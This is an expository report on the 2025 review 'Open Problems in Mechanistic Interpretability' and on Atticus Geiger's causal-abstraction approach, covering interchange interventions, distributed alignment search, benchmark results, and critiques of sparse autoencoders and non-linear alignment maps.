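# Atticus Geiger and the 2025 review "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability"

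## The review, its authors and Geiger's part in it

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by its internal mechanisms. Developers design the training process for a modern AI system, and training sets the numbers that turn an input into an output, but in almost all cases the developers do not understand the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what the field could not yet do to address this. Atticus Geiger, one of the review's 29 authors, bases his research on causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements a given algorithm.

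A network processes an input in stages, computing a new list of numbers at each stage from the earlier lists. These numbers are its activations for that input. People seldom learn much by reading activations, but they can by changing them. Sharkey and colleagues give an example with two unfinished sentences, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". An experimenter runs the sentence about Italy through a language model and saves the activations at one internal point, then runs the sentence about France and replaces the activations at the same point with the saved ones. If the model then answers Rome instead of Paris, the activations at that point carry information about which country the sentence names. Because both sentences ask for a city, this swap cannot show where the model stores the information that the answer is a city.

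An intervention means setting an internal value by force and observing what changes downstream. When the new value comes from a run on another input, as it does here, this is called an interchange intervention. Many researchers use "activation patching" to mean much the same thing.

Sharkey and colleagues separate mechanistic work from two other kinds of interpretability. Some researchers build models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. Others ask why a large model made a particular decision, usually by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. Mechanistic researchers ask how a network solves a whole class of problems. The review defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal with it.

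Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the word "mechanistic". In *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an undated set of lecture slides, Geiger lists four senses of the word and credits them to a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe. Two are cultural and refer to communities of researchers. The other two are technical. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, while the narrow one requires an account of the network's causal mechanisms. The review's usage falls between these two technical senses. Its authors write about the mechanisms behind a network's ability to generalise, but they also count as mechanistic some methods that detect only correlations.

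### How the review came about

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put the review together for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funded the work and commented on drafts. The authors posted it on 27 January 2025. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal with public peer review, published a revised version in September 2025.

The review lists 18 affiliations, or 19 institutions if King's College London and Imperial College London count separately. Six authors were at Apollo, including the first two, Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai. Anthropic and MIT had three authors each, and Google DeepMind and Northeastern University had two each. Each of the other thirteen authors, including Geiger, was the only one from their institution.

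These people came from different research programmes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had worked on learned dictionaries of activations. Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo had proposed taking apart a network's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, instead of its activations. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus studied how structure forms during training. The review had to be acceptable to all of them, although their approaches compete for the same researchers and money, so its judgements on any one approach are best read with that in mind.

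### What it covers

The review's three main parts cover methods in 18 pages, applications in eight, and the social and political side of the field in three.

Most of the part on methods covers reverse engineering, which Sharkey and colleagues divide into three steps. The first is decomposition, which means dividing the network into parts that researchers can study one at a time. The obvious candidates, neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text), work poorly because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. The most popular alternative when the review appeared was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. These items are then used as the parts.

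The next step is description, in which researchers form a hypothesis about what a part does. They can work from causes, for instance by collecting the inputs that activate the part most strongly and looking for what they have in common, or from effects, by intervening on the part and observing the output. The first method is easy but can mislead. In a 2021 experiment that the review cites, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the top-activating sentences for directions in the activations of BERT, an early language model. The annotators read very different meanings into the same direction depending on which collection of text the sentences came from.

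A description therefore needs validation, a test of whether it predicts what the network does. In one of the review's examples, Nick Cammarata and colleagues believed they knew how an image-recognition network detected curves, so they built simple replacements by hand for the parts in question and put them into the network. If a hypothesis fails its test, the researcher revises either the description or the decomposition beneath it. Sharkey and colleagues call it regrettably commonplace for researchers to skip validation and treat hypotheses as conclusions.

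The case for starting from the network's parts is that a network may solve a problem in a way nobody would think to look for. Neel Nanda, who also co-wrote the review, and colleagues trained a small model on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. A person might solve such sums by carrying, but the model had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as combinations of waves. The researchers recognised this method only in retrospect, and would have missed it if they had searched only for carrying.

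In the concept-based approach, researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with a human concept such as "dog" and looking for it in the network. They usually use a probe, a classifier trained to detect the concept from the network's activations. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so it can find only concepts that researchers have already thought of and defined well. A probe also detects only correlation, so it may identify "dog" accurately from activations even if the network never uses that information to produce its answer. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses, which they must then confirm by other means, such as interventions.

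One remedy is to use data in which the concept itself changes. For example, an experimenter can replace the dog in a picture with a cat and record how the output should change. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger developed with colleagues, uses such data to learn which linear subspace of the activations carries a given variable. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" lists DAS both among the interventions that help to describe a part and among the improvements on probes. Both placements make sense because a person has to supply the variable, as in the concept-based approach, but DAS looks for activations that change the output when the experimenter replaces them, which a probe does not do.

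In practice, researchers mix the two approaches. In circuit discovery, a case study in the review, they choose a task in human terms, treat the network as a graph of connected components, and use interventions to find the part of the graph that matters for the task. They then try to explain what each component does. The authors object that choosing the task this way already imposes a human category on the network. They cite evidence that a circuit can match the network's average performance on a task but poorly predict its behavior on individual examples.

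The applications in the second part include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing its behaviour and forecasting what it will do in new situations. The review also covers scientific uses, citing a project in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters. The part on society begins with policy, including how knowledge of a model's internals might help companies meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It then says that, as of 2025, interpretability had produced few tools that made leading AI systems safer in practice. The authors also warn against overselling the field, and reject as false a claim that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made to a committee of the British House of Lords in 2023. The firm had argued against regulation on the grounds that recent advances had "resolved"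 the black-box problem.

### Geiger and the Pr(Ai)²R Group

Geiger came to the subject from the study of language. Geiger's curriculum vitae lists three Stanford degrees: a bachelor's in symbolic systems and a master's in computer science, both finished in 2019, and a doctorate in linguistics, finished in December 2023 with Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard as advisers. Geiger's early work was on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In an undergraduate thesis, Geiger examined whether neural networks trained on that task can reason by the rules of natural logic, a system that derives such conclusions from the wording of sentences. Correct answers alone can't show that they do, because a network might reach them by a shortcut. In 2020 Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Potts reported that such models "partially embed" theories of negation and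 of how word meanings entail one another. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" cites that paper as an early use of interventions. A paper on causal abstraction in neural networks followed in 2021.

In October 2023, shortly before finishing the doctorate, Geiger used a grant from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, to start a remote non-profit, the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, or Pr(Ai)²R Group. It offered remote internships to students around the world and did research "grounded in theories of causality and abstraction". Open Philanthropy later recommended another grant, of $737,000 over two years, for research led by Geiger, open course materials and a mentoring programme. Good Ventures, the foundation that published the award, dates it to September 2024, four months before the review appeared.

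In May 2025, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues published *Causal Abstraction*, the group's main theoretical statement, which sets out a formal basis for mechanistic interpretability. Four of its eleven authors, including Geiger, listed the group as their affiliation, and the other seven listed Stanford.

Geiger's position since then is less clear, but the best-supported current affiliation is Goodfire, an interpretability company. In May 2026 Goodfire published a series of articles on the curved shapes that activations form inside networks, and Geiger is the first author of the opening piece, *The World Inside Neural Networks*. Geiger is also a joint senior author of a technical paper from the same month by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, whose code is in Goodfire's repository. A copy of the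 author list for Bhalla, Geiger and colleagues (2026), *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives Goodfire as Geiger's only affiliation. However, Geiger's undated homepage gives Geiger's current role as principal investigator of the Pr(Ai)²R Group. No available source confirms whether the group is still active, and its last known grant, which was for two years, would have run out around September 2026.

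### What Geiger contributed to the review

The journal version ends with a statement of who did what. Sharkey managed the project, did much of the planning, writing and editing, and reconciled the contributors' perspectives where necessary. Chughtai worked on the framing and the final manuscript and drew all the figures. The statement also credits all 29 authors, listed by their initials, with initial writing and editing of "various sections" and with comments on drafts, but does not specify who worked on which sections. According to a note beneath the abstract of the January 2025 version, the text is Apollo's synthesis of many perspectives and does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution.

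The available record does not show which passages of the review Geiger wrote. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" cites at least five papers with Geiger as first author, in passages on interventions, probes, training networks to follow a chosen causal structure, and the theoretical foundations of decomposition, but any of the 29 authors could have written those passages. The review also reports an argument that distributed alignment search (DAS) can lead researchers to illusory mechanisms, and adds only that other researchers contest it, citing a reply on which Geiger is second author. Geiger may have worded this neutrally out of restraint, or another author may have written it.

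Geiger has also written with other signatories of the review. Geiger wrote with Nanda in 2023 about how language models represent sentiment, and ML Anthology, a bibliographic site, lists 2026 papers with David Bau and Mor Geva. Tom McGrath, who signed the review for Goodfire, co-wrote the Goodfire articles.

Evidence of Geiger's views has to come from work under Geiger's own name, and most of those papers also have several authors. Geiger is the sole author of two sources, the lecture slides and a talk published three months before the review, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* (Geiger, 2024). Geiger opened the talk by dividing what interpretability might offer into the abilities to predict, control and understand models. The review's definition makes prediction and practical success the test of understanding, whereas Geiger listed understanding separately. However, the opening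 remarks of a talk are weak evidence of a considered disagreement.

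## Geiger's view that an explanation must survive intervention experiments

The claim that a network adds numbers by carrying is a claim about causes. Some value inside the network should work as the carry, so changing that value should alter the answer just as changing the carry would. In Geiger's view, researchers should accept the claim only after they make such changes and see the predicted results. In the October 2024 talk, Geiger described intervention experiments as "hypothesis testing".

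The argument for this view is that weaker kinds of evidence leave too much unexplained. Many algorithms give the same answers, so a network that adds every pair of numbers correctly may carry digits or may have memorised a table. A probe can't settle which, because wherever the network holds both ones digits, the probe can learn to work out the carry from them even if the network never does. A complete record of the network's arithmetic would be accurate but useless to a human reader. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, down to its weights, but lack a simpler description that is faithful to those facts. Geiger and colleagues also warn against "just-so" stories with no connection to the model's internal workings.

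Experiments on networks are also unusually easy, because researchers can set any internal value exactly and rerun the computation as often as they like. Scientists have applied causal abstraction to weather patterns and human brains too, but they can rarely set variables at will in those systems. Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about a network's structure can meet "the highest standard of rigorous falsification".

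### Swapping the carry

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule for computing it from the others. Geiger's lecture slides give one for adding two-digit numbers. Its inputs are the tens digit and the ones digit of each number. Its one intermediate variable, the carry, is 1 if the ones digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. (The slides print the condition as "greater than 10", which would make 13 + 27 equal 30.) The last digit of the answer is the last digit of the sum of the ones digits. The rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry.

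A neural network is also a causal model, in which the activations are the variables and the weights determine the rules. Suppose a researcher believes that a network implements this addition algorithm and that its activations at a certain layer and position store the carry.

In 17 + 25 the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47 they sum to 7, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. The researcher runs the network on 17 + 25, the base input, but replaces the activations of the chosen part with those from the run on 30 + 47, the source input. To get a prediction, the researcher makes the same change in the simple model, keeping the digits of 17 and 25 but setting the carry to 0. The tens digits now give 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the last digit is still 2, so the network should output 32.

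The number 32 is informative because it is the wrong answer to both sums. A network that adds correctly would not normally produce it from either input. Other hypotheses about the part lead to other outputs:

| What the part stores | Value in 17 + 25 | Value in 30 + 47 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | – | – | 42 |
| The carry | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 12 | 7 | 37 |
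| The last digit of the answer | 2 | 7 | 47 |
| The whole answer | 42 | 77 | 77 |

A probe could easily fail to distinguish the carry from the sum of the ones digits, since the sum determines the carry. The swap distinguishes them because one gives 32 and the other gives 37.

A single swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many. Swapping the activations from 16 + 28, where the carry is also 1, into 17 + 25 should leave the answer at 42. Running 30 + 47 with the carry from 17 + 25 should give 87 instead of 77. In the talk, Geiger described the work as "aggregating a lot of these intervention experiments".

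A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the hypothesis specifies both an algorithm and a location in the network. If the output stays at 42, the network may still use a carry but store it somewhere else, or keep a second copy that the researcher did not change. If the output is 77, the researcher probably intervened after the network had put the answer together. Only failure at every plausible location counts against the algorithm itself, and even then the researcher may not learn what the network does instead. For example, a network that added by Fourier transforms, like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, would presumably fail the carry test everywhere, but those failures would not show that it used Fourier transforms.

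### From single swaps to causal abstraction

Stating the general condition requires a precise link between the two models, which Geiger and colleagues call an alignment and this report calls the alignment map. The map has two parts. The first assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of network variables and leaves out the rest of the network. The second translates each group's activations into a value of the corresponding simple variable, for example by specifying which activation patterns count as a carry of 1.

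In practice, researchers choose the groups and use the inputs to determine the translation. The simple model gives a carry of 1 for 17 + 25, so the activations that input produces in the chosen part count as a carry of 1. If two inputs with different carries produce identical activations there, this step alone refutes the hypothesis, because no consistent translation exists.

Causal abstraction holds when the order of intervening and translating makes no difference. A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model, and must get the same outcome both ways. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write this as

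$$\tau\big(L_{i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ the simple model, $x$ an input, $i$ an intervention and $\tau$ the translation. In the 2025 theory, the equation must hold for every intervention on the network that has a counterpart in the simple model. Interchange interventions are central for this reason, because they use activations taken from a real input, which always have an interpretation, whereas an arbitrary number forced into the network may not correspond to any value of the carry.

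Networks trained on complex tasks are unlikely to satisfy the condition perfectly, so researchers measure how often it holds. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two models give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\tau\big(L(b_j \leftarrow s_j)\big) = H\big(\tau(b_j) \leftarrow \tau(s_j)\big)\Big]$$

The expression $L(b_j \leftarrow s_j)$ is the network's output on base input $b_j$ after the aligned part's activations are replaced with those from source input $s_j$. The right-hand side is the simple model's output after the same swap, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

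In this example, an IIA of 50% is no evidence for the hypothesis, because the score would be about that high even if the chosen part had no influence on the answer. A network that adds correctly would then give the ordinary answer after every swap, which matches the prediction whenever the two sums have the same carry. Two random ones digits sum to 10 or more in 45 cases out of 100, so two random sums have the same carry about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505).

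### Distributed alignment search

In early tests, researchers assumed that each variable had its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this assumption can mislead, using a network with two internal neurons that computes whether two inputs are both true. The weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8, which gives the correct answer for every input.

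Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron stores the first input. On the input (false, true), the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94. If the guess is right, giving the first neuron its value from (true, true), which is 0.60, should change the answer to "true". The sum reaches only 1.54, so the prediction fails. But if the researcher rotates the coordinates back by 20 degrees, each input lies along its own axis. Swapping in the value from (true, true) along the first axis brings the sum to 1.88, and the network answers "true". The network did contain the algorithm, but each input was spread over both neurons.

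In a large network nobody can guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from swaps, as follows for a single variable such as the carry:

1. The researcher freezes the network's weights and picks a point in the network, where the activations form a list $h$ of $d$ numbers.
2. The researcher picks a number $k$ and starts with $k$ random directions in the space of activations. The directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. They form the rows of a matrix $R$.
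3. The network processes a base input and a source input, which gives $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$. The researcher combines them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

4. The network finishes processing the base input with $h_{\text{new}}$ in place of $h_{\text{base}}$.
5. A training algorithm compares the output with the answer the simple model gives after the same swap, such as 32, and adjusts $R$ slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs, keeping the directions orthonormal.

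Multiplying by $R$ gives the $k$ coordinates of the difference between the two runs, and multiplying by $R^{\top}$ turns them back into activations. As a result, $h_{\text{new}}$ matches the source along the learned directions and the base in all others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

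Training changes only $R$, so the network cannot learn to carry during the search. The learned directions might still fit only the training pairs, which is why *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) measures accuracy on intervention data held out from training. The researcher also has to find a good $k$ by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns how many dimensions to use.

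Sharkey and colleagues note that DAS needs more specialised data than a probe does. Each example needs a base input, at least one source input, the variable to swap and the correct output after the swap. For addition, the simple model supplies those outputs automatically, but they are much harder to specify for a vague concept such as politeness. Before the search begins, someone must name the variable and write down how it affects the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where".

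### What the first experiments found

In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. They trained a small network on the task and looked for those two intermediate results in its first layer. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the best case, while the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%.

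They also tried a rival model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. This model also solves the task perfectly, so they could not rule it out from the network's answers alone. Under intervention it scored between 49% and 55%, about chance level. The comparison is good evidence that the test can separate algorithms with identical behaviour, though the scores are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs.

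The second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word. DAS again found a perfect match, for a variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". The researchers then searched inside the learned subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. BERT had apparently stored the two words there without yet computing the relation between them. The first search couldn't have revealed this, because swapping both words also swaps the relation. A description of what a subspace contains can therefore be wrong even when IIA is 100%. In the equality network, the same follow-up search scored about 51%, which suggests that the network computed an abstract relation.

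Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which have no algorithm to find. In small networks, DAS could not raise accuracy above chance, but accuracy rose when the internal layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The paper presents the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. However, the result in oversized networks shows that, with a large enough layer to search, DAS can find a partial fit in a network that has learned nothing. A later proof goes further and shows that unrestricted alignment maps make the test trivial, and critics have argued that DAS can find illusory mechanisms even with linear maps.

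DAS nevertheless located variables better than the other methods tested in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), while SAE features did no better than plain neurons. The benchmark scores methods by intervention, which is also what DAS trains on, so the result shows that DAS does well at the task it is trained for. It is weaker evidence about discovering variables nobody has named. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions improved substantially in a later competition on the same benchmark.

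### A common language for other methods

*Causal Abstraction* makes the broader claim that the theory provides a foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Geiger and colleagues describe about ten existing methods in terms of the theory, including activation patching, circuit analysis, SAEs and steering (altering activations to push a model towards some behaviour). For each method, they identify a simple causal model and a matching set of interventions.

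Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given part of the network. It corresponds to a simple model with a causal chain from input to part to output. If the part carries the whole effect, this chain is a causal abstraction of the network. In ablation, researchers disable a part and observe how the network's behavior changes. The simple model then has a variable that records only whether the part has been disabled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) counts as only an approximate translation of the activations into new variables, because it never reconstructs the activations perfectly.

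The translation shows how much each method tests. The simple model for ablation has no variable for the values a concept can take, so ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how it uses it. Causal scrubbing, a method from Lawrence Chan and colleagues, starts from a hypothesised algorithm but uses it only to choose which activations to swap in, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. Steering can push activations into states that no input would produce, so it may control a network without revealing how the network reasons. Geiger and colleagues say that a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the model, but that the reverse does not hold.

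Researchers can express all these methods in the theory, but it does not determine which method they should use. It also does not determine which simple model to use, which parts to study or how much accuracy is enough. Geiger and colleagues accept this, treating the choice of parts as an empirical hypothesis and saying that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation.

### How far the review shares this outlook

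"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" takes much of the same approach. Sharkey and colleagues list interchange interventions among the causal methods for finding what a part of a network does, and say that DAS uses interventions as a training signal. One of their tests of a description is whether it predicts counterfactuals, meaning what the network would do if something were different.

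Both works also treat a successful probe as only a starting point, and Geiger and colleagues add a follow-up test. The directions a linear probe reads define a subspace, and a researcher can swap the values in that subspace between runs, as in DAS. If the output changes as predicted, the subspace carries information the network uses.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" treats intervention as one form of validation among several, alongside tests such as replacing a part of the network with a hand-built substitute. Geiger's theory gives it more weight, defining a network's implementation of an algorithm as matching the algorithm's behaviour under intervention. This standard is stricter but applies to a narrower kind of claim. A researcher who only wants to predict when a model will fail need not claim that it implements any particular algorithm.

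Geiger does not expect researchers to work through the mathematics each time. After the October 2024 talk, a questioner asked whether it was a problem that people usually check their hypotheses in an ad hoc way. Geiger replied that the full formalism is "basically never necessary". In the talk, Geiger instead asked researchers to decide in advance what would count as success and to hold themselves to it. Geiger's example of doing this well was Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose interpretability team had tested its hypotheses seriously and concluded that the approach was not a viable way forward. Geiger continued to teach the causal approach, covering causal abstraction, interchange interventions and DAS in a fall 2025 lecture included in Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures*.

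## Whether causal abstraction can say which parts of a network to study

Sharkey and colleagues directly judge Geiger's approach in only one sentence. They write that work grounding the field in causality has "not yet yielded canonical causal mediators" on which to base a method for decomposing networks. In the journal version of September 2025, this sentence appears alongside a call for researchers to try very different ways of dividing a network.

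A causal mediator is an internal part through which an input affects the output. Researchers measure its importance by its indirect effect, which is how much the output changes when they intervene on it. Almost anything inside a network can be a mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compared whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons and directions that run across many neurons. A researcher can test neurons one at a time, but a layer of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible groups, or more than a million for 20 neurons. Directions can match human concepts where neurons do not, but finding them requires another tool, such as a probe or an SAE.

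A canonical mediator would be a type of part that theory picks out in advance, so that researchers could divide any network in the same way before they had a hypothesis about any task. Causal abstraction does not provide one. In the carry example, the researcher has to choose both the variable and where in the network to look for it. Geiger and colleagues accept this, so they would probably also accept the review's conclusion as a description of the current state of the field.

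The gap matters to Sharkey and colleagues because the later steps of reverse engineering depend on how the network is divided into parts. If the parts are mixtures, as neurons often are, their descriptions will be mixtures too. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread across several layers.

### Sparse autoencoders and their critics

Older methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, can return no more directions than a layer has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more concepts than that, which is possible if only a few are active at a time. An SAE can allow for this because its dictionary can contain far more directions than the layer has neurons. It also needs no labels, so unlike DAS it may find concepts nobody thought to look for.

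Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless raise many objections to SAEs, including that the rewritten activations lose too much information. When researchers put an SAE with 16 million dictionary items into GPT-4, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but a dictionary with one item for every data point would explain nothing. Sparsity is also an imperfect proxy for interpretability, because an SAE trained to be very sparse may split one concept into many narrow ones.

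The items also depend on the training data. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good item for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one. This is a problem for researchers' hope that SAEs would find a network's fundamental units. An SAE also returns its items as an unordered collection, which doesn't show how the concepts are arranged relative to one another.

Another objection is that SAEs divide a network's activations but not its weights. An SAE might find a feature that is active whenever a sum needs a carry, but the feature would not show how the network computes the carry from the ones digits, because the weights do that computation. Sharkey and colleagues therefore suggest decomposing the network's parameters. In the terms of causal abstraction, this would mean dividing the rules of the causal model instead of its variables. The review presents this as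 a promising direction but reports no test in which it beats SAEs. Goodfire published a paper on interpreting the parameters of language models in May 2026, so researchers outside Apollo have also taken up the idea.

Geiger's main objection to SAEs is missing from the review's list. In the October 2024 talk, Geiger pointed out that SAEs learn only from the activations a network produces when it runs undisturbed, and compared this to "doing science without ever doing experiments". An audience member replied that a network has no hidden variables, so complete observations should be as good as interventions. Geiger disagreed, because the training data do not include what happens downstream when someone changes an activation.

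Geiger's argument is the stronger one for ordinary SAEs. An ordinary SAE is trained only on the activations at one layer. If later layers didn't use half of the information in those activations, the SAE would still learn dictionary items for it. Two networks with identical activations at that layer would get identical dictionaries, even if their later layers used the activations in opposite ways. Transcoders, a variant trained to predict the next layer's activations, avoid part of this problem, but they too are trained on runs without interventions.

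Geiger also argued that SAEs lose their purpose once a researcher can say precisely what a feature should do, because the researcher then already has the data to train a better one directly. They could use a probe for prediction, steering for control or DAS for understanding. Geiger conceded that SAEs might still find a feature nobody had thought of.

### What the benchmark found

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), on which Geiger was joint first author, tested the claim about stated concepts. In its causal-variable track, Mueller and colleagues used the open models GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were two-digit addition, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, school science questions, facts about cities, and working out who received something in a sentence.

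For each task, they wrote down a simple causal model and chose swaps that would distinguish its variables. In the multiple-choice task, the network might first find the position of the right answer and then look up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has options A to D, with the fourth correct, and the source question has options K to N, with the second correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer B, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer L.

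DAS was free to construct new directions for each variable. The other methods started from ready-made parts (neurons, PCA directions or items from publicly available SAEs), and a learned mask selected which of them to swap. As a baseline, the researchers swapped the whole list of activations. These are some of the scores, as the percentage of swaps with the predicted output, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

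| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions (Gemma-2) | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, science questions (Gemma-2) | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| A city's continent (Gemma-2) | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carry (Llama-3.1) | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
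| Carry (Gemma-2) | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS had the highest average across layers for every variable except the carry in Gemma-2. It did not always score highest at the best layer. For the answer letter in the colour questions, DAS reached 97% in Gemma-2, while swapping everything reached 100%. SAE features averaged lower across layers than plain neurons for every variable on which both were tested.

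The masks, like DAS, were trained on the benchmark's own measure of success, so the SAE features had the same kind of help as the neurons. This makes the SAEs' poor results stronger evidence for Geiger's view that SAEs are the wrong tool for a concept someone can already state. The results don't show that SAEs did poorly because they were trained without intervention data, since the benchmark did not include an SAE trained on interventions.

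Here the method hardly found the carry, the variable used above to explain interchange interventions. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 scores as chance level and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They suggest that the models may not use a carry at all, or may store it in a form that linear methods miss. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and a researcher in this position would want the independent guidance about which parts to study that the review finds lacking.

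One response is to allow more flexible maps. In the follow-up competition, a team added non-linear functions to the training of DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that, on Llama-3.1, the simpler of the team's two methods raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70%, and for its continent from 75% to 84%. For the carry, it scored 53% and DAS scored 54%. The organisers warned that such flexible methods need more controls, because they might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

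### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turned this worry into a theorem. DAS restricts the alignment map to a rotation or reflection of the activations, which the researcher can undo after a swap. The general definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, and Sutter and colleagues asked what follows from that. They made five assumptions:

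1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts of finite length.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. The authors prove that this almost surely holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, before training, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
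4. The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some map. Each input produces different activations, so a complicated enough map can assign to them whatever values the algorithm's variables have on that input. After a swap, the map must convert the new combination of values back into activations. It can use any activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist.

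A network that had memorised all its sums from a table could pass the carry test in this way. When a researcher put the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, the map would set the network's activations to ones that produce 32. The network would get a perfect score even though nothing in it represented a carry.

Most of the assumptions are mild for the networks researchers usually study. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples, so the paper also includes experiments.

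They first repeated Geiger's hierarchical equality experiment. With linear maps, the score for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the two intermediate results are available early and then disappear. The drop vanished with non-linear maps, so a conclusion about where a network holds a variable can depend on the type of map.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names recur. For the non-linear map, they used a second neural network that could run in reverse. On untrained models with random weights, IIA reached 100% at every size.

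This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. It is possible because the map only has to produce the right answer after a swap. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the random model gives its usual useless answer. A swap creates a combination of values that would not normally occur, and training can adjust the map until that combination leads to the right name.

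Two other results from Sutter and colleagues make this problem less serious. The map had low IIA when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. In the equality task, IIA for one algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this second result to a map that was still too weak, since the information seemed to be present in the network.

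Linear maps gave much more sensible results on Pythia. They came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. The authors admit that this tempts them to believe in linear representations, but they know of no principle that would justify that conclusion. The dilemma in their title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables stored in other ways, while those who allow every map can confirm anything.

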